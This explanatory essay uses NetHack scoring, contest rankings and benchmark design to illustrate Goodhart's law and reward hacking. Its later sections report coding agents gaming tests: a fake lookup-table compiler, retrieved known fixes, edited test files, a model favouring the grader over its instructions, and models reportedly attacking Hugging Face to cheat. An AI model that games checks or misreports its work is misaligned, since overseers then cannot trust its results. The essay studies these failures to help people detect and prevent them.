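A program can keep earning points in NetHack without getting near the end of the game. A 2021 contest used the game's score to rank programs that had not won, and its organisers later questioned that choice.

### What winning takes

The player controls one character, who starts at the top of a dungeon about 50 levels deep. The character has a role, such as Valkyrie, Healer or Tourist, and some roles are much weaker than others. Death is permanent, and the next game takes place in a newly generated dungeon.

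Players call winning *ascending*. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, and NetHack Wiki's *Ascension run* describe the last stages:

1. Kill or rob the Wizard of Yendor to get the Book of the Dead.
2. Go down to a particular square deep in the dungeon and perform a ritual there.
3. Enter the sanctum at the bottom and take the Amulet of Yendor from the high priest of Moloch.
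4. Climb back to the top, fighting the Wizard on the way.
5. Cross the Elemental Planes to the Astral Plane, find the high altar of the character's own god and offer the Amulet there.

The character also has to complete a quest and collect several other special items. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) write in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* that a winning game takes hundreds of thousands of steps, each a single keystroke in the software they used.

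### How the game awards points

NetHack Wiki's *Score* lists everything that earns points. For a character who dies, the main terms are

score ≈ 4*E* + 0.9*G* + 50(*D* − 1) + 1,000*T*.

*E* is the total experience value of the monsters the character has killed, *G* is the gold gained since the start, and *D* is the deepest level reached. *T* is the number of levels reached beyond the 20th, capped at 10. Players also earn many small awards, such as 10 points for identifying a scroll by reading it and 4 for drinking foul water from a sink.

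Going deeper adds few points at first. Going from level 1 to level 5 adds 200 points, the same as killing monsters worth a total of 50 experience points. From level 21 to level 30, each new level adds 1,050 points, but few characters live long enough to get there.

Ascending, which wins the game, doubles the score so far rather than adding a fixed bonus. The doubling applies only if the character has kept its original alignment (its allegiance to law, neutrality or chaos). The player then gets extra points for any valuable gems, amulets and artefacts the character is carrying.

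A player who has few points therefore gains few by winning. In version 3.6, the lowest possible winning score is 12,200, in a dungeon whose sanctum is on level 45. All of these points come from depth, with 50 × 44 = 2,200 for the levels and 10,000 for going far enough beyond level 20. To score this low, a player has to earn no points from kills, drop all their gold and change alignment to avoid the doubling. Players generally consider low-scoring wins more prestigious than high-scoring ones.

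Most winners score far more than this. Hambro and colleagues found that a sample of 20,000 human wins averaged 6.98 million points. According to the NetHack Wiki, one player used a bug that duplicates gold to win with about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ points, the largest number the game could store.

Doubling the score on a win gives a player who wants only points a reason to win, but also to delay winning. Suppose a program can win at any time, and can earn another 1,000 points by spending 1,000 turns killing monsters. Doing so before it wins adds 2,000 points to its final score. With no risk of death and no time limit, it should keep killing monsters and never win, as with the point loops in CoastRunners and Kangaroo.

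Now suppose that every 1,000 turns of fighting carry a 1% risk of death, and that a dead character keeps its points but loses the chance to double them. With *S* points, winning immediately gives 2*S*, while fighting for another 1,000 turns first gives an average of

0.99 × 2(*S* + 1,000) + 0.01 × *S* = 1.99*S* + 1,980.

This is more than 2*S* when *S* is below 198,000, so the program should keep fighting until it has 198,000 points and then win. But this calculation applies only to a program that can already win.

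### The 2021 NetHack Challenge

The NetHack Challenge invited people to build a program that could beat the game, using any method. The organisers, who included researchers from Facebook and several universities, ranked programs by their number of ascensions (wins), breaking ties by median score and then by mean score. They also chose the characters' roles, so that every program had to play weak roles as well as strong ones.

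The contest ran for 144 days and received 631 submissions. Finalists could have three versions of their program tested on 4,096 games each. Across more than half a million evaluation games, no program ascended, so all entrants tied on the true objective and the tie-breaker decided the ranking.

AutoAscend, a program made of hand-written rules, won the contest with a median score of about 5,300 points. Hambro and colleagues describe this as only just above a beginner's score. It did much better with strong characters, and one in 20 of its Valkyries scored more than 30,000. Some programs in the contest passed 100,000 points in games they went on to lose. Those scores were at least eight times the lowest possible score for a win.

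Rule-based programs took the top three places, and the best had a median score almost three times that of the best neural entry. Even that entry, RAPH, used a neural network only to fight when a monster was near and followed hand-written rules the rest of the time.

One reason for the gap is that NetHack shows only one level at a time. AutoAscend kept a record of every level it had visited, including the items, shops, altars and stairs. Its programmers also wrote separate strategies that could interrupt one another, so the program stopped exploring to fight when a monster appeared, and stopped fighting to heal in an emergency. A neural network had to learn such behaviour from its rewards, and it earns no points for remembering a staircase's location when the character first sees it. Both of the winning rule-based teams had originally planned to enter the neural track, but found their hand-written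 programs easier to improve.

### Staying near the entrance

Many entrants' programs stayed on the early levels to kill monsters, which the organisers called "camping". Two of the top three neural entries appear to have left the first level only by accident, when a character fell through a hole or teleported.

Camping suited the way the contest ranked scores. The early levels have fewer dangerous monsters, so a weak character lives longer there and has more time to earn points. A bolder program might sometimes do extremely well, but a median gives no credit for how high the best games go. Suppose two programs play five games each:

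| Program | Scores | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays near the entrance | 2,000, 2,500, 3,000, 3,500, 4,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Goes deeper | 500, 800, 1,000, 20,000, 60,000 | 1,000 | 16,460 |

The program that goes deeper has a much higher mean score, but the cautious program ranks first. If the deeper program had won even one game, it would have ranked first regardless of its median score.

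The organisers used the median to encourage entrants to build programs that could play any role, because a few lucky games with a Valkyrie would not make up for hundreds of early deaths with a Tourist. But continuing a game that was already well above a program's median did not improve the program's final result, so some programs ended such games early to save time for the rest of the evaluation.

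Camping on the top levels can't go on indefinitely, because characters need food and can run out if they do not explore. Hambro and colleagues found that many characters died while fainting from hunger, and thought that camping probably contributed. AutoAscend's programmers reported that three simple rules about food brought a significant improvement, especially for roles that are bad at fighting. The program ate safe, fresh corpses first, then its rations, and prayed only when the character was fainting.

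The extra rewards that entrants used in training also favoured fighting. Kakao Brain, whose program was entirely neural, trained separate networks for five of the harder roles. Wizards received a bonus for killing monsters with spells, Rangers for firing at them, and Rogues and Tourists for throwing things at them. Healers instead received a reward based on changes in their health. These rewards taught useful skills, but none directly encouraged a character to go deeper into the dungeon.

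Camping probably didn't keep any of these programs from winning. AutoAscend camped less strictly than some of its rivals, and its Valkyries still rarely reached level 10. A program that had gone further down would probably have died there. Camping did more harm to the research, because entrants spent months improving their programs' survival and fighting near the entrance when they could have worked on the rest of the game. The boat in CoastRunners learned its strategy on its own, but people chose camping for many of the NetHack programs because of the ranking.

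Hambro and colleagues defended the score as a rough guide because good players usually get more points. But the organisers concluded that score and ascensions are "not always well-aligned", and that future contests might need a different objective. They suggested giving credit for particular achievements on the way to winning, as the annual Junethack tournament does. The checkpoints in TextQuests are similar.

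### BALROG: how often did people win from here?

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a set of six game environments for testing language models, replaced the NetHack score with a forecast based on human games. NetHack is the hardest of the six. The researchers considered the score a poor measure of progress because winning scores range from a few hundred thousand points to several million. The lowest and highest scores on the wiki are much further apart.

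The researchers' measure uses two numbers that NetHack already keeps, the deepest dungeon level the character has reached and its experience level, which rises as it gains experience points. They used a large collection of human games to calculate, for each dungeon level and each experience level, what percentage of the players who reached it went on to win. A model's progress is the higher of its two percentages.

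Suppose that 1,000 people reached dungeon level 10 and 80 of them later won, while 1,000 people reached experience level 8 and 50 of them later won. A model that reached both levels would get 8% for its dungeon level and 5% for its experience level, and its progress would be the higher of the two, 8%. A character still at dungeon level 1 and experience level 1 counts as 0%, and an ascension counts as 100%.

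This measure corrects an important fault in the score, which can rank a losing game above a win. A program can't get 100% without winning, however many monsters it kills. The measure also excludes small awards, such as the points for drinking from a sink.

The language models of 2024 did very badly. The best, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged about 1.6% over five games, and many models got 0%. The best single game reached only dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. Lack of knowledge about the game was not the main obstacle. When asked, GPT-4o correctly described the danger of eating rotten food, but it often died from eating it when it played.

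### Could a program cheat by diving?

BALROG's measure could also reward the wrong behaviour. People who reach dungeon level 10 have usually spent time strengthening their characters, which is partly why some of them go on to win. A program could instead run from staircase to staircase with a character that has barely fought anything. It would get the same percentage for reaching level 10, although its chance of winning might be close to zero.

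Taking the higher of the two percentages makes this easier, because neglecting the character's experience does not lower the result. Dying does not lower it either, since the measure uses the deepest level the character ever reached. The models' instructions also encouraged descent. The models were told to get as far as possible and to look for the stairs to the next level, and their list of available actions included teleporting to another level for characters with that ability.

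Camping can raise a program's percentage under this measure too. A program that stays on the first level and kills enough monsters gains experience levels, and its percentage rises as it would for a human player with the same experience.

Taking the lower percentage would discourage both strategies. A character that dived to dungeon level 10 while still at experience level 1 would get 0%, and so would an experienced character that had never left dungeon level 1. But it would also give little credit to a strong character on an early dungeon level, which may have a good chance of winning. A forecast based on dungeon level and experience level together would be better, but it would need enough human games for every combination, including unusual ones. Even then, it would not show whether the character was carrying the items it needed.

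None of this mattered much in 2024, when the models could hardly get past the first few levels and the researchers used the measure only to compare them. It would matter more if someone trained a program to maximise the measure, because diving may be much easier to learn than playing well.

### Winning as an instruction

A person can tell a language model to win instead of giving it a score to maximise, but this can go wrong too. In sessions recorded on asciinema, a site for sharing recordings of computer terminals, a programmer gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 the goal of winning NetHack. In one game, it left the dungeon without really playing, which ends the game but does not win it.

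The programmer then changed the goal to winning "by ascending". In the next game, the model again left the dungeon without playing. It may have taken "ascending" to mean going up the stairs, or it may have chosen an ending it could easily reach. In one of two further attempts with the same goal, it gave up on the first level. In the other, it restarted repeatedly before deciding that the goal was unattainable.

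Kenny, the programmer who reported the September 2026 win, had watched several models struggle early that year. Kenny had built them a *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game, and believed that a model would need an extremely well-designed one to win. The model that won, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, wrote its own harness, and Kenny neither contributed code nor read what Astra had written.

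Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie on Hardfought, a public NetHack server. It came close to winning on its first attempt and won on its third, after 37,140 turns. Its harness gave it the screen text and some structured information about the game. Astra could send several actions at once and had helper programs for tedious tasks. It kept notes in files, so it did not have to rely on one very long conversation to remember what had happened.

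The model could also consult outside information, including the game's source code. *The Teleport Contest* (2026) puts NetHack 5.0, a newer version than the one Astra played, at 442,901 lines. The code contains the exact rules for monsters and objects, but it does not show what is on the unexplored levels of a particular dungeon. Many human players also study the code or read guides based on it, and AutoAscend's programmers used the code to calculate damage in fights.

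Points probably played little part in Astra's win. Kenny judged the attempts by whether they ended in ascension, and NetHack shows the running score only if the player turns on a setting. Astra did not need frequent rewards because it could read about the Amulet and plan how to get it. Its notes and helper programs may also have helped it apply what it knew, as GPT-4o had failed to do with rotten food.

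People can still pursue the score for its own sake. *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things* describes how one player reached the top of a server's NetHack 5.0 leaderboard in August 2026, with 29,926,212 points, by using bugs that a language model had found.

### One win or many

Astra's win does not show how often it would succeed, especially with a weaker character. Hambro and colleagues list the Valkyrie among the easy roles, and entrants in the 2021 contest could not choose to play only easy roles. Ryan and colleagues work at Antithesis, a company whose search system beat several Nintendo games. They argue that earlier wins by programs, including Astra's, were narrow and depended on luck and beginner-friendly roles.

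One earlier program, SWAGGINZZZ, won very quickly in 2019 with a difficult role, the Tourist, by predicting the game's random numbers. NetHack's developers soon removed the weakness that made this possible.

In November 2026, Ryan and colleagues reported that Antithesis' search system could find a way to win within five minutes for nearly 80% of *seeds*, the numbers that determine a game's random events. Among the seeds it solved, the median time was under two minutes. The system can return to a saved state when a character dies. Astra had to win on a live server, where each death meant starting again in a new dungeon.

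## Goodhart's law and the two kinds of failure

More search can make a losing program win, or it can make the program collect more points and still lose. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two kinds of failure by giving the program more lookahead or training, without changing the number it maximises, and measuring the true objective separately. If the true objective improves, the original loss was a planning failure. If the true objective stalls or falls while the number keeps rising, the loss was an objective failure.

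### Applying the lookahead test

For the test to work, the discount factor has to stay fixed, because changing it changes the total that the program maximises. The extra lookahead also has to be large enough, which for an Othello program that counts discs can mean searching to the end of the game. A program with a wrong model of the game can fail the test even if its objective is fine, as with the bridge programs that search each deal as if everyone could see all the cards.

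Few researchers have run this test directly, so many of the entries below are predictions from how each game works.

| Game and number maximised | Effect of more lookahead or training | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros., values in memory | No help at the coin ledge until Murphy corrected the weights; would probably help at the pit | Mixed |
| Pac-Man, values in memory | Would probably find the last dots | Planning |
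| The Karate Kid, values in memory | Might save the special kicks, but the opponent's health would still not count | Mixed |
| Tetris, values in memory | Would complete lines, but would still pause on a lost board | Mixed |
| Othello, disc difference | A few more moves may not help; a search to the end would | Planning, but hard to cure |
| Chess, piece count | Stops sacrifices that only delay a loss | Planning |
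| Pig, average points | Would still hold at 20 when the opponent is about to win | Objective |
| Go, average score | The score-trained program stopped improving at a low level | Probably objective |
| Quake III, standard points | Training levelled off below strong human players | Probably objective |
| Seaquest, score | Deeper search scored far more | Planning |
| Montezuma's Revenge, score | Better exploration reached the distant rewards | Planning |
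| Bowling, clipped score | Would still avoid strikes | Objective |
| CoastRunners, score | Would still circle in the lagoon | Objective |
| Q*bert, score | Might find something better than jumping off the pyramid | Unclear |
| Kangaroo, score | Would still fight if punching earns more | Objective |
| Zork I, score | A search that reached the ending would keep the lantern; a shorter one might not | Mixed |
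| Bridge, expected points | No help while the program assumes it can see the cards | Neither, because the forecast is wrong |
| Poker, expected chips | No help unless the program learns from the bets | Neither, for the same reason |
| NetHack, score | Would survive longer, but could keep collecting points and delay winning | Mixed |

A wrong diagnosis can waste a lot of work. At the coin ledge, Murphy kept improving his search when the main fault was in the weights. A designer who saw DQN score 0 in Montezuma's Revenge could make the opposite mistake by replacing a score that was a good guide to progress.

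### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

Charles Goodhart stated his law in a 1975 paper on UK monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". A central bank might notice that two quantities move together, try to control one by fixing the other, and find that they no longer move together.

The simpler version, about a measure that becomes a target, came later, and researchers disagree about its source. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) credits Strathern (1997), while *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern form to Hoskin (1996).

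Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four mechanisms that can separate a measure from a goal.

In *regressional Goodhart*, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the option with the highest measure also selects for lucky noise. Monte Carlo Go programs have this problem. If a program plays 1,000 random games for each of 100 moves, and every move has a true win rate of 50%, luck will give the top-scoring move a measured win rate of about 54%.

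*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when the measure tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but not at extreme values. In CoastRunners, a boat that gets further along the course passes more targets, so in ordinary races a higher score probably means more progress. But the highest scores come from the lagoon, where the boat makes no progress.

In *causal Goodhart*, a measure rises alongside the goal but does not cause it, so raising the measure directly does not advance the goal. During Murphy's recording of Super Mario Bros., the frame counter went up while Mario advanced, because Murphy was playing well as time passed. Playfun could raise the same counter by letting Mario stand still. Similarly, if a program took a weak character down to NetHack's deeper levels, depth would no longer be correlated with winning.

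*Adversarial Goodhart* needs a second party with a different goal. The organisers of the 2021 NetHack Challenge wanted wins, but some entrants aimed for a higher median score and had their programs end good games early. Manheim and Garrabrant call failures caused by incentives *cobra effects*, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

The categories overlap. The boat in the lagoon is a case of extremal Goodhart, but it is also a cobra effect if OpenAI is the party using the score and the program is a separate party responding to it.

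### Is a planning failure an example of Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law describes cases where optimising a measure breaks its relationship with the goal. In a planning failure, a higher score still brings the program closer to winning, but the program has not raised the score enough. Playfun died in Pac-Man with 13 dots left, and eating them would have raised the score and finished the level. On this reading, only objective failures are examples of Goodhart's law proper.

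The opposing view is that both kinds of failure are examples of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant's conclusion lists "myopic consideration of goals" among the machine-learning errors that their mechanisms help to explain. Chess provides a good argument for including such errors. A program that searches three moves ahead maximises the piece count at the end of those moves, not the count it will have later. The first count usually predicts the second. But when the program searches thousands of positions for the highest count, it tends to pick positions where a loss lies just beyond the moves it searched, as in Berliner's example of the doomed bishop.

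The two views differ on which number is the measure. Berliner's program is an example of Goodhart's law if the measure is the piece count where the search stops, but not if it is the piece count over the rest of the game. The narrower reading, which excludes the program, is more useful to a designer because it separates losses that more search will fix from those that need a different number.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, would narrow the law further, arguing that regressional Goodhart does not belong in it. Height helps in basketball, but a coach who picks the tallest player will seldom get the best one, even though height remains as good a measure as it was before. The post suggests keeping the name for failures beyond this unavoidable error. Manheim and Garrabrant instead call the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four, because no inexact measure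 can avoid it.

### Choosing the best of 100

To calculate how much harm this kind of error does, suppose a designer picks the policy with the highest proxy from 100 candidates. The proxy equals the goal plus an independent error. The goal and the error are each normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The variances of the goal and the error add up to 2, so the proxy has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's proxy therefore averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5.

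Gao and colleagues give a formula for the goal in this situation. When both averages are 0, it is

expected goal = proxy × Var(goal)/[Var(goal) + Var(error)].

The two variances are equal here, so the expected goal is half the proxy, or about 1.8, and the other half is luck. A designer who could see the goal directly would have found a candidate with a goal of about 2.5.

If the designer chooses from 10,000 candidates, the expected proxy rises to about 5.4 and the expected goal to about 2.7. The proxy still overestimates the goal, but more selection keeps improving the goal, so this is not an objective failure by the lookahead test. A designer who knows the variances can also correct the overestimate by halving the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat for this reason.

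### When a few errors are enormous

The result changes if the error is *heavy-tailed*, which means that very large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the usual definition: for every positive *t*,

e^(*tx*) × P(error > *x*)

grows without limit as *x* increases. A normal distribution fails this condition because its extreme values become rare too quickly.

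Suppose the goal is still standard normal, but the error is always at least 1 and exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*². One error in 100 is above 10, and one in 10,000 is above 100. Among 100 candidates, the largest error is typically about 12. The goal rarely exceeds 3, so the error usually decides which candidate wins, and the winner's expected goal is only about 0.3. Among 10,000 candidates, the largest error is typically about 120, and the winner's expected goal falls to about 0.03. The larger search therefore gives a worse result on average, little better than picking at random.

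*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this pattern is general. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy values. In the example, a candidate's expected goal value falls from about 0.3 at a proxy value of 10 to about 0.03 at a proxy value of 100. The Q*bert bug resembles this kind of error because it was worth nearly a million points in a game where other good programs scored thousands.

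When a score's errors are independent of the goal, choosing the highest-scoring candidate may be no better than choosing at random. On average it can't be worse, because whatever the error, a candidate that does better on the goal is more likely to be chosen. In CoastRunners, a boat that stays in the lagoon to collect points can't also finish the race, so the error was not independent of the goal and the result was worse than a random choice.

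### Why almost every proxy is hackable

A designer might hope to find a proxy that can never lead a program in the wrong direction. Skalse and colleagues worked out when this is possible. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

Here *J*₁(π) is the average total that policy π earns under one reward function, and *J*₂(π) is its average total under the other. If no two policies satisfy this condition, the pair of reward functions is *unhackable*. This can be true even if two policies earn equal average totals under one function but not under the other.

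"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always follows a fixed plan, because a plan with a higher proxy score never cleans fewer rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning just the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

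Policies that involve chance make agreement between objectives much harder. A Go program that can choose its result for certain can safely maximise the margin, because a larger margin never turns a win into a loss. The section on Pig and Go opened with a choice between a certain win by 1 point and an even gamble on winning by 40 or losing by 2. On a scale from 0 for the loss to 1 for the win by 40, the certain win is worth 1 if only winning matters, but 3/42, or about 0.07, if the margin matters. The gamble is worth 0.5 either way, so the two objectives rank the choices in opposite orders, which makes them hackable.

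The same argument works in general if a program can choose at random between whole policies. If two reward functions place a policy at different points between the best and the worst, some gamble between the best and the worst will fall between those points, and the functions will rank that gamble and the policy in opposite orders. Two reward functions can give the same ranking throughout only if each policy falls at the same point under both, which makes them equivalent.

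Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all policies that choose actions at random with probabilities set by the current situation, an unhackable pair of reward functions must either be equivalent or include a *trivial* function, which gives every policy the same value. The same is true across only the policies that are close to the best, or only those that are nearly free of randomness. Potential-based shaping produces an equivalent reward, so it is safe but can't repair a bad reward.

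The result is different for a finite set of policies, such as all those that involve no randomness. Skalse and colleagues stated that if such a set contains at least two policies that behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this. With only two policies, for example, a proxy that prefers one of them must either agree with the true reward, which makes it equivalent, or reverse the order, which makes it hackable. The corrected theorem represents each policy as a point, given by how often the policy takes each action in each situation, and requires that these points do not all lie on one line.

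The definition is also very strict, because a pair counts as hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders, even two that no learning program would ever find. Skalse and colleagues point out that hackability by no means guarantees hacking. A designer therefore needs to know how far a program can raise a hackable proxy before the true reward falls.

### When to stop optimising

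Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They used small artificial worlds, such as grids, trees and random networks of situations. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, mixed them to make proxies at various distances from the true reward, and optimised each proxy increasingly hard. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

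Their explanation treats each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and each reward function gives a direction to move in.

The same thing happens in two dimensions. A walker in a fenced field wants to go north but follows a compass that points 60° too far east. In the open, each metre walked still takes the walker half a metre north. Then the walker reaches a fence that runs 30° south of east. Each metre walked southeast along the fence still gains half a metre in the compass's direction, but it also takes the walker half a metre south. The compass's error is the same throughout, but following it helps only until the walker reaches the fence.

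The researchers derived a rule for stopping in time. If the designer knows that the true direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's direction, the program should stop when each unit of movement raises the proxy by less than sin θ times the steepest possible gain. In the field, θ is 60° and sin θ is about 0.87. The walker gains 1 per metre in the open but only 0.5 along the fence, so under this rule the walker should stop at the fence.

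The stopping rule prevented a fall in the true reward in every experiment. However, it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ would fall, even though the actual one might have kept rising. On average, it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type of world. It also gives no protection if the designer's estimate of θ is too small.

Karwowski and colleagues also varied the discount factor, which is close to testing different lookaheads, and found that short-sighted programs lost slightly less true reward from over-optimisation. On a scale where the difference between the worst and best policies is 1, the fitted loss rose from about 0.003 with a discount factor near 0 to 0.01 with one near 1. The trend was weak and individual results varied a great deal, but it fits the changed fork in the first section, where a program with a short lookahead finished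 by luck.

### Proxies that work under ordinary play

*Correlated Proxies* notes that designers usually choose a proxy by imagining how people normally behave and picking a number that tracks success under that behaviour. The paper therefore defines both proxies and reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human play. A reward function counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, *r*, with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. The two need not be related elsewhere.

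The paper's clearest example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true objective is short journeys for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, journeys get shorter as average speed rises. But a program trained to maximise average speed learned to block the slip roads, so that traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars waiting to join it stood still.

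A theorem in the paper gives a limit on how badly this can go. If improvements are measured in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy, then

true improvement ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)].

The quantity χ² measures how far the program's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. If the program spends a share *p* of its time on a particular action in a particular situation, and the base policy spends a share *q*, then χ² is the sum of *p*²/*q* over every combination of situation and action, minus 1.

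In a simplified version of CoastRunners, players might spend 1% of their time in the lagoon, while a program spends 50% there. Then χ² is 0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99 − 1, or about 24. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the proxy would have to improve by more than 2.1 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement in the true reward. The theorem gives no guarantee if the program does something that never happens under the base policy.

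This suggests subtracting a penalty based on χ² from the proxy during training. In the traffic simulation, where higher scores are better, the base policy scored about −2,280 and the program trained on speed alone scored −57,380. A program trained with the penalty scored −1,150, close to the −930 of one trained on the true reward. But the researchers reported results for the penalty strength that did best on the true reward, out of those they tried. A designer who could not measure the true reward would need another way to choose the strength.

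Companies that train language models on human preferences have usually used a penalty based on *KL divergence*, which averages the logarithm of *p*/*q* over the program's behaviour. It grows much more slowly than χ² when a program does something unusual. For example, if the base policy takes an action once in a million attempts, and that action earns a million points by mistake, a program that takes it once in a thousand attempts gains about 1,000 points on average. The program's KL divergence is only about 0.006, while its χ² is about 1.

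When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a program can favour ever rarer actions with ever larger errors, so its proxy score can rise without limit while the KL divergence stays near 0. *Catastrophic Goodhart* concludes that a KL penalty does not solve this problem.

It also matters whether the penalty applies to single actions or to the situations they lead to. In a simulation of insulin treatment, small changes to each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising unusual situations improved on the base policy, but penalising unusual doses did not.

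### Over-optimised reward models

The best-known measurements of this rise and fall come from language models. Developers often train these models to score highly on a *reward model*, which predicts which written answers people will prefer, as the reward predictor did for Atari clips.

Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, instead and treated its scores as the true objective. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices to serve as proxies. They optimised answers against these proxies using reinforcement learning and *best-of-n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

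They measured the distance *d* from the original language model as the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-*n* sampling, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so choosing from 100 answers gives a distance of about 1.9. The true score followed these curves:

- best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The values of α and β depend on the method and the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at a distance of 2, which takes about 150 answers. It falls back to its starting level at a distance of 4, which would take about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

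Independent normal errors could not have caused the fall, because the true score would have kept rising, as in the best-of-100 example. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers tend to be better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well beyond the point where extra length helps.

Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak true score. A larger language model started from a higher true score but peaked at about the same distance. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the true score at any given distance, though the researchers warned that this could depend on their settings.

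These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, but later work found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measured how the peak in true reward depends on *M*, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. The peak followed *a* + *b*√(ln *M*) from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Over that range the square root rises only from 2.5 to 3.6, so 500 times as much data raises the peak only modestly.

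### Coding models that pass the tests

Programmers often judge code by whether it passes automated tests, and they now use the same tests to guide AI models that write code. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, but the researchers hid other tests that combined those features as a real user would.

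One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. This fake compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests, so searching longer produced a worse result.

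Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, the agents wrote parts that worked separately but not together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its feature for grouping records could not use columns from joined tables.

Zhao and colleagues also tracked the gap between visible and hidden pass rates as the search continued. It did not disappear, and the worst cases often got worse. This is weaker evidence than the compiler result, because the gap can grow while both pass rates improve. Some agents may also have lacked the skill to combine the features. Adding visible tests of combined features narrowed the database's gap from 35 percentage points to 9, but widened the compiler's by 25 points.

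Agents can also look up the answer instead of working it out. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a test that includes real bugs programmers have since fixed. In 63% of its successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix, mostly from the public web. When Jain's team blocked the web and removed the project's history, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model could therefore have solved most of these problems without looking them up, but the original score still overstated its ability to fix a new bug.

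Telling models to work honestly has had limited success. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and 57.1% of the judgements on the submitted solutions found reward hacking. Instructions that stressed valid work lowered the rate by about 6 percentage points. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites 2025 tests by the evaluation organisation METR in which the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original instructions and 95% when the instructions told models to use only the methods the designer had probably intended. The most serious case Rogero describes is from July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face and other victims, apparently to cheat on tests.

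The best way to detect a failure depends on its kind. *EvilGenie* (2025) let agents write the expected answers into their code or edit the test files. A language model judging the solutions was very good at spotting clear cases, and hidden tests added little. Hidden tests are probably more useful for the failures in *SpecBench*, where each part of the code can look sensible.

Results are mixed on whether more capable models take shortcuts more often. Zhao and colleagues found smaller differences between visible and hidden results for stronger models. Jain found that blocking the shortcuts lowered newer models' scores more than older ones', except for OpenAI's GPT models.

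A stronger model needs shortcuts less but is better at finding them, so both results are plausible. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks with opportunities to skip checks or tamper with the evaluation. Rogero reports that some models that completed the standard tasks honestly began to cheat on harder versions. In those cases, a planning failure may lead to an objective failure, because a model that can't find an honest solution can still raise its score by cheating.

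Rogero also describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3, an OpenAI model, tasks whose instructions conflicted with what the automatic grader would reward. The model strongly favoured what the grader would reward over the instructions, and did so more as training went on.
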